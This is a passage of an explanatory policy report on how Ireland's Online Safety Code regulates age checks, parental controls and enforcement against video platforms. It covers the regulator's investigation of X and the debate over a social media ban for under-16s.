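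The respondent who called the technology immature also suggested that a phone's or computer's operating system might one day check a user's age once and pass the result to every app. This could reduce the number of companies handling identity documents. The Code already allows this, since a platform may rely on a check carried out elsewhere. A device-level check is less reliable when a family shares a tablet, because the adult who set it up may not be the person watching.

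### Evasion

A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country, which helps them avoid an age check only if the platform treats visitors from that country differently. Providers based in Ireland must follow the Code across the EU, so an Irish teenager who appears to be in Lisbon should meet the same check. A teenager who appears to be in Brazil would avoid it if the platform checks only European visitors.

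AVPA, the trade body for age-check companies, wanted the regulator to follow Ofcom in prohibiting sites from promoting VPNs, but the Code does not do so. Section 12.4 requires platforms' terms to forbid users from bypassing age checks. This is unlikely to deter a child who has already lied about their age, so the guidance's call for technical protections matters more.

Pornography sites in Britain had to introduce robust age checks in July 2025. In October, Pornhub said that its UK traffic had fallen by 77%, as The Irish Times (2026) reported. Pornhub has a commercial interest in showing that such laws reduce its traffic. Nobody knows how many of the missing visitors were using VPNs, and the figure also combines children whom the checks shut out, adults who refused them and people who went to other sites. It suggests that checks change behaviour a great deal, but it does not measure how many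 children stopped watching pornography.

The regulator's Youth Advisory Committee expected users to get round the rules in other ways, including by making screen recordings, sharing between platforms and moving to unregulated competitors. Its members still felt that the benefits of age assurance outweighed these problems.

### Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds

The Code treats 16- and 17-year-olds as children for pornography but not for the mandatory parental controls. Technology Ireland objected to treating everyone under 18 alike and proposed separate age bands. The regulator answered that Irish law usually sets the limit at 18 and that the under-16 threshold for parental controls already reflects children's growing maturity. It added that platforms can distinguish between age groups under Part A where appropriate.

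This is a reasonable compromise for a 17-year-old, whose privacy suffers if a parent can restrict what they watch. But the threshold depends on a platform's terms, not on who uses it. A service that sets its minimum age at 16 is exempt from section 14 even if many 13-year-olds have accounts, and Part B does not require it to look for them. The regulator would have to act under Part A, which requires parental controls only as appropriate.

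### Pornography sites based elsewhere

Godfrey noted that most platforms based in Ireland do not permit pornography, and none of the nine on the regulator's register in September 2025 is a dedicated pornography site. Section 12.3 may therefore have little to apply to currently. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, has a billing subsidiary in Dublin, but a subsidiary can bring a provider under Irish jurisdiction only if the provider is not itself based in the EU.

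A child can therefore face an effective age check on X but none on a foreign site. Godfrey responded that the regulator was working with the European Commission and its counterparts on a common approach. The Code also does not cover links between the two kinds of site. The draft guidance mentioned "out-linking", in which an innocuous post leads to pornography elsewhere, but the regulator removed the reference because the practice did not arise on every type of service.

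Cuan, the Irish state agency for domestic and sexual violence, suggested in 2025 that the government consider tighter age checks for pornography sites, drawing on the UK's law. A similar Irish law could fill part of the gap, though EU rules would limit what Ireland could impose on sites established in other member states.

### The digital wallet

A digital credential could ease the conflict between accuracy and privacy. An authority that already knows a person's date of birth would confirm that they are over 18, and their phone would pass on that fact without a name or document. Ireland plans to offer this through a Government Digital Wallet, a smartphone app that will also hold a driving licence and birth certificate. The Department of Communications said in June 2026 that the wallet would "support compliance" with the Code.

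Work on Ireland's digital identity wallet is behind schedule. *New digital wallet to be tested within months* (The Irish Times, 2025) reported plans for a pilot in the first quarter of 2026, but the pilot began only in July (The Irish Times, 2026). EU law requires a wallet by the end of 2026, and in late October a columnist was still describing this as an opportunity for Ireland (The Irish Times, *With EU presidency, Ireland has chance to implement digital identity wallet*, 2026).

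The European Commission has developed a separate age verification app. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said it was free and ready to use, and named Ireland among seven front-runner countries planning to build it into their national wallets (Cork Safety Alerts' *EU Age Verification App “Ready” as Ireland Named Among Front-Runner Countries*). The app is open source, so anyone can inspect its code.

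The Irish Times' *State’s digital wallet plan is a gift for cybercriminals* (2026), an opinion column, objected on privacy grounds to making adults prove their identity to reach pornography. The Irish wallet will be linked to social welfare records, so privacy will depend largely on whether it can keep proof of age separate from its other data. The Irish Times' *Proving age and complying with roadside garda checks among potential uses* (2026) reported that the wallet will be optional and that older forms of identification will remain valid. That protects people who don't want the app, but platforms will need another way to check their ages.

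Very large platforms must accept digital wallets by December 2027, according to Tom Quinn of the news site DIGIT. He also cited a report that no social media company had firmly agreed to join the Irish pilot. In July 2026 an EU expert panel recommended a minimum age of 13 for social media across the Union. If that became law, platforms would probably need the age checks at sign-up that the regulator left out of the Code, and the wallet may eventually be used for those as well as for access to pornography.

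## The two start dates and the record of compliance

Coimisiún na Meán, the regulator, gave platforms 28 days to prepare for the general duties in Part A of the Code and nine months for Part B, which contains the rules on age checks and parental controls. It made this decision on 17 October 2024 and published it on 21 October. When it consulted platforms in July 2024 about applying the Code to them, its preliminary view was that they needed no transition period.

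### Why the regulator changed its mind

Most of the written replies concentrated on this point. Several respondents called immediate application disproportionate or unfair, and some asked for extra time for Part B. Those who named a period wanted at least 12 months. One suggested that the regulator could apply the Code immediately but use its discretion over enforcement. The Youth Advisory Committee unanimously favoured immediate application. Its members argued that platforms had already had a long time to prepare and that they move quickly when it suits them commercially.

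Irish law requires 28 days' notice before a code takes effect, so Part A could not start before 19 November 2024. The regulator saw no need for longer notice. Part A takes its wording from the Directive, which the EU revised in 2018, so the regulator considered that platforms had already had plenty of warning.

For Part B, Coimisiún na Meán accepted that platforms might have to build new software and adapt their moderation systems, and that this would be harder for some than for others. It also wanted to give them a chance to comply before it took enforcement action, and cited its legal duty to act proportionately and fairly. The harm that the content does to children and the public was a reason to keep the implementation period short.

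The regulator did not explain why it chose nine months, which looks like a compromise. It noted that platforms had not taken the opportunity to give details of the work Part B would involve, so it had little evidence for judging whether they needed a year.

Ireland also had a financial reason to bring in Part A quickly, though the regulator did not list it. Part A contains the duties the Directive requires, and Ireland risked owing a further €10,000 under the Court of Justice's judgment for each day without them. Over the 244 days between the two start dates, that would have come to €2.44 million.

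A platform that could not meet the July deadline could ask for an extension, but only for specific provisions of Part B and only in exceptional circumstances. It had to show the regulator that it could not introduce the measure in time despite making every effort. In its decision, the regulator did not commit to publishing these requests or its answers, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a platform that lacked a feature in August 2025 was breaking the Code or had permission to be late.

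### Between November 2024 and July 2025

In these eight months, platforms had to take whatever measures from the Directive's list were practicable and proportionate, allowing for the time they had to prepare for Part B. The list includes age verification, and self-declaration of age is not acceptable under either Part A or Part B. A platform that carried pornography in January 2025 therefore could not wait until July to act, but it could argue that an interim measure was enough while it built a proper system.

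One respondent asked whether a platform that meets a requirement in Part B also meets the corresponding one in Part A. The regulator answered that the two sets of duties are separate and apply at the same time. On that view, a platform with a reliable age check on pornography could still breach Part A if young children easily come across other videos that harm them.

### How the regulator enforces the Code

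Enforcement starts with supervision, in which the regulator's staff review a service and ask the provider what it is doing to comply. If the answers are inadequate, the regulator can compel the provider to supply information by issuing an information notice under section 139O of the Broadcasting Act. A provider that fails to comply with the notice risks criminal liability and a fine of up to €500,000, according to Coimisiún na Meán. A company that truthfully replied that it had no age checks would comply with the notice but would give the regulator evidence that it was breaking the Code.

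If concerns remain, the regulator's Investigations team can open a formal investigation under Part 8B of the same Act, which may end in a fine. The maximum fine is €20 million or 10% of relevant annual turnover, whichever is greater, so a company with a turnover below €200 million can be fined more than 10% of it.

Section 9.2, the defence that a measure is impracticable or disproportionate, is likely to help small platforms most. Respondents to the 2024 consultation pointed out that some designated services can develop their own technology while others have to buy it. Udemy, which sells online courses, had 4.1 million monthly users in the EU that year, compared with 105.9 million for X and 433.8 million signed-in users for YouTube. The regulator accepted that a platform's resources will influence the form of its measures, but said every platform still has to protect children.

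### X's record

X is the first platform to face a formal investigation under the Code. In June 2025 the regulator served an information notice on its provider, X Internet Unlimited Company, because the company's earlier answers did not give it enough information to judge whether the company was protecting children. The notice concerned Part A, since Part B did not yet apply. X had to reply by 22 July, the day after the deadline for Part B.

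After that deadline passed, the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, said in reply to journalists' questions that an initial review had found no evidence that X had taken measures to comply with the age-assurance rule for pornography. It had further concerns, including about the availability of parental controls, and gave X until that Friday to explain what it had done. X then introduced age checks.

On 8 September 2026 the regulator opened its investigation, which it announced in Molloy's *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026). By this time its concern was that X's age checks might not be effective, whereas in July 2025 it had been unable to see any. It also suspected that X's parental controls lacked the minimum functions, were hard to find and did not come to the attention of new users. The investigation covers five provisions:

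- section 12.10, on effective age assurance for adult-only video content
- section 14.1, on parental controls over video that may impair children's development
- section 14.2, on the minimum functions of those controls
- section 14.4, on drawing users' attention to them
- section 14.5, on offering them to new users at sign-up

The questions about parental controls should be easier to settle. Investigators can open a new account, see whether X offers the controls, and compare them with the four functions the Code lists. The effectiveness of an age check is more a matter of judgment because there is no published error rate to measure it against.

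Neither the regulator's announcement nor the Irish Examiner's *X being investigated as media regulator raises online safety code concerns* (2026) included a response from X, and the regulator appears not to have announced an outcome by early December. X's pending appeal against the Code probably won't stop the investigation, since the points before the Court of Appeal concern the ban on restricted content and the suspension of users, neither of which is under investigation.

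### The other eight services

Much less is known about Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, Tumblr, Udemy and YouTube. The regulator said in July 2025 that it was reviewing all the designated platforms. Because X's case was the first of its kind, none of the other eight had faced a formal investigation under the Code before September 2026. The lack of an investigation is weak evidence that they comply, since the regulator may still be examining them or may have raised problems with them privately.

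Most of the eight also may not need age assurance under Part B. When the regulator applied the Code in October 2024, it singled out Reddit and X as services that allowed sexually explicit material, and Reddit has since left its jurisdiction. X may therefore be the only one of the nine with a substantial amount of pornography that would require an age check.

CyberSafeKids, an Irish children's charity, found that YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram still relied solely on people stating their own age when they opened an account, according to The Irish Times' *Measures to keep young children from accessing online platforms failing, says CyberSafeKids* (2026). Relying on stated ages does not in itself breach Part B, and Snapchat is not one of the named services. The practice could still matter under Part A, which also covers videos that are unsuitable only for younger children.

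On parental controls, Meta told a parliamentary committee in May 2026 that its "teen accounts" on Instagram and Facebook restrict what appears in a teenager's feed and that parents can limit it further (Sherlock, *Meta 'constantly innovating' to tackle risks to underage users, committee told*). Whether these tools meet the Code depends on details such as whether a parent can block videos from people the child doesn't know. LinkedIn and Udemy are probably lower priorities because the regulator considered in 2024 that neither was likely to attract children generally, although Udemy has some courses for them.

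Section 17.3 requires platforms to give the regulator reports on complaints. These could show, for instance, whether one platform takes much longer than another to answer parents, but the public can make such comparisons only if someone publishes the reports. Platforms must also draw up plans for media literacy under section 17.1, meaning users' ability to understand and judge what they see.

### Investigations under the Digital Services Act

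The regulator's investigations into TikTok, LinkedIn and Meta concern the DSA and provide little evidence of whether platforms comply with the Code. By September 2026 it had opened five DSA investigations within a year, into X, TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook and Instagram. It was also involved in four that the European Commission had opened into TikTok, X and the online retailer Shein.

Coimisiún na Meán (2025) opened the TikTok and LinkedIn cases on 2 December 2025 over the platforms' tools for reporting illegal content. It suspected that the tools were hard to use and did not let people report child sexual abuse material anonymously. It also suspected that their design misled people into reporting a breach of the platform's terms when they meant to report a crime. The Facebook and Instagram cases, from May 2026, concern recommender algorithms, which the Code leaves to the DSA.

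Investigations under both laws follow Part 8B, but the maximum fine under the DSA is lower, at 6% of turnover. A provider under a DSA investigation can also sign a binding agreement to fix the problem.

### Whether the regulator is too slow

The X investigation began almost 14 months after the deadline for Part B and nearly 22 months after the deadline for Part A. Some of this delay is defensible. X was challenging the decision to apply the Code to it, and the High Court did not reject that challenge until 29 July 2025. A regulator also has good reason to collect evidence carefully, since a flawed case against a large company could fail in court. These reasons explain less of the 13 months between the judgment and the investigation.

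The DSA review of reporting tools offers some evidence for trying supervision first. It began in September 2024, and by December 2025 several providers had made significant changes after talking to the regulator, without a formal investigation. If most companies respond this way, supervision can help more users than a long case against one company. However, the regulator was still assessing whether the changes worked, and it had taken about 15 months to open cases against TikTok and LinkedIn.

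The regulator has also needed time to build capacity. In late 2025 its Digital Services Commissioner, John Evans, told members of parliament that the regulator had reached a "level of maturity" to step up enforcement, according to the Irish Examiner's *Media regulator expects to have up to eight probes ongoing*. He expected up to eight investigations to be under way a year later. By September 2026 the regulator had opened six, one of them under the Code.

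In January 2026 the Ombudsman for Children's Office argued that the rules give companies "too much discretion" over how they keep children safe, which makes it difficult to monitor them and enforce the law, according to the Irish Examiner's *Social media firms have 'too much discretion' over children's online safety*. This is a fair criticism of Part A, which leaves the choice of measures to each platform.

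The criticism that the regulator has been slow is stronger for parental controls, because Part B lists what they must do. The regulator raised concerns about X's parental controls in July 2025, and more than a year later it was only beginning to investigate whether they had the minimum functions.

### Calls for stronger powers

In May 2026 the media committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, recommended higher fines for breaches of the Code and stronger investigatory powers for the regulator. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee calls for limits on social media algorithms* reported that it also called for deadlines for platforms to respond. The regulator had not yet opened an investigation under the Code, so nobody knew whether the existing maximum fine was too low to deter a large platform. Deadlines would address delay more directly than higher fines would.

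An official from the Department of Media told the same committee in February that pursuing individuals at companies that break online safety laws "isn't off the table" (Irish Examiner, *Young people may see social media ban as 'punishment', Dáil committee hears*).

In September 2026 the regulator was pushing for a more drastic sanction, under which platforms would be "removed from market" if they do not protect children (Loughlin, *Regulator pushes for online platforms to be 'removed from market'*, 2026). A rich company can treat a fine as a business expense, but it cannot easily absorb the loss of its users. Removal would also deprive adults of everything lawful on the service, so the regulator would presumably reserve it for companies that had resisted every other measure. The threat might make platforms more cooperative during supervision, but carrying it out would require a careful and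 probably slow case.

### The October 2026 report and a ban for under-16s

A second parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Children and Equality, began hearings on children and social media in December 2025, including two public sessions with young people. It published its *Report on Technology, Social Media and Children* (2026) in October 2026. The committee wanted platforms to disable addictive features by default and thought a blanket ban for under-16s was unlikely to be a comprehensive solution, according to The Irish Times' *Addictive online features should be disabled by default* (2026). Its chair, Keira Keogh, said that infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as the user moves down the page, holds children online "far beyond what they would want".

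The Code addresses excessive viewing only through the time limits in parental controls, which work only if a parent finds and uses them. Turning off infinite scroll by default would also help children whose parents don't use these controls.

In July 2026, the Government still favoured a blanket ban on social media for under-16s, after the EU's expert report had proposed a total ban only for under-13s (The Irish Times, *Government favours blanket ban on social media for under-16s despite EU proposals*, 2026). Under the EU proposal, younger children could use social media only alongside an adult, and access for those aged 13 to 18 would depend on how safe companies made their platforms (Irish Examiner, *Michael McGrath*). Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister, said parents across the country widely agree that children below a certain age should not be on social media.

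A survey the regulator published in September 2026, in Heslin's *Online Safety & Children’s Digital Lives* (2026), found less enthusiasm for a ban. MLex's *Irish regulator says 69% of children favor online-safety education over social-media ban* (2026) reports that 69% of children and 49% of parents and caregivers preferred teaching children about online safety to a ban. Among children, 67% said a ban would not work because children would get round it; 43% of parents agreed and 23% disagreed. The comparison doesn't show how many parents oppose a ban, since someone who prefers education may want both.

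The media committee had also declined to recommend a ban. Its chair, Alan Kelly, said that no expert witness had called for one, that children could evade it with a VPN, and that it might push them towards unregulated services. Sinn Féin, an opposition party, similarly said that a ban may drive teens to "darker, unregulated, corners of the internet", as Finn reported in *Sinn Féin says under-16 ban may drive teens to 'darker, unregulated, corners'* (2026).

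A ban has one practical advantage over the Code, which is that checking whether a platform lets under-16s open accounts is simpler than judging whether its many features are safe enough for them. But a ban would need effective age checks at sign-up, and it could weaken the Code's existing protections. If it made every platform raise its minimum age to 16, the duty to provide parental controls would no longer apply to any of them, and a 14-year-old who got past the age check could have an account with no parental controls.
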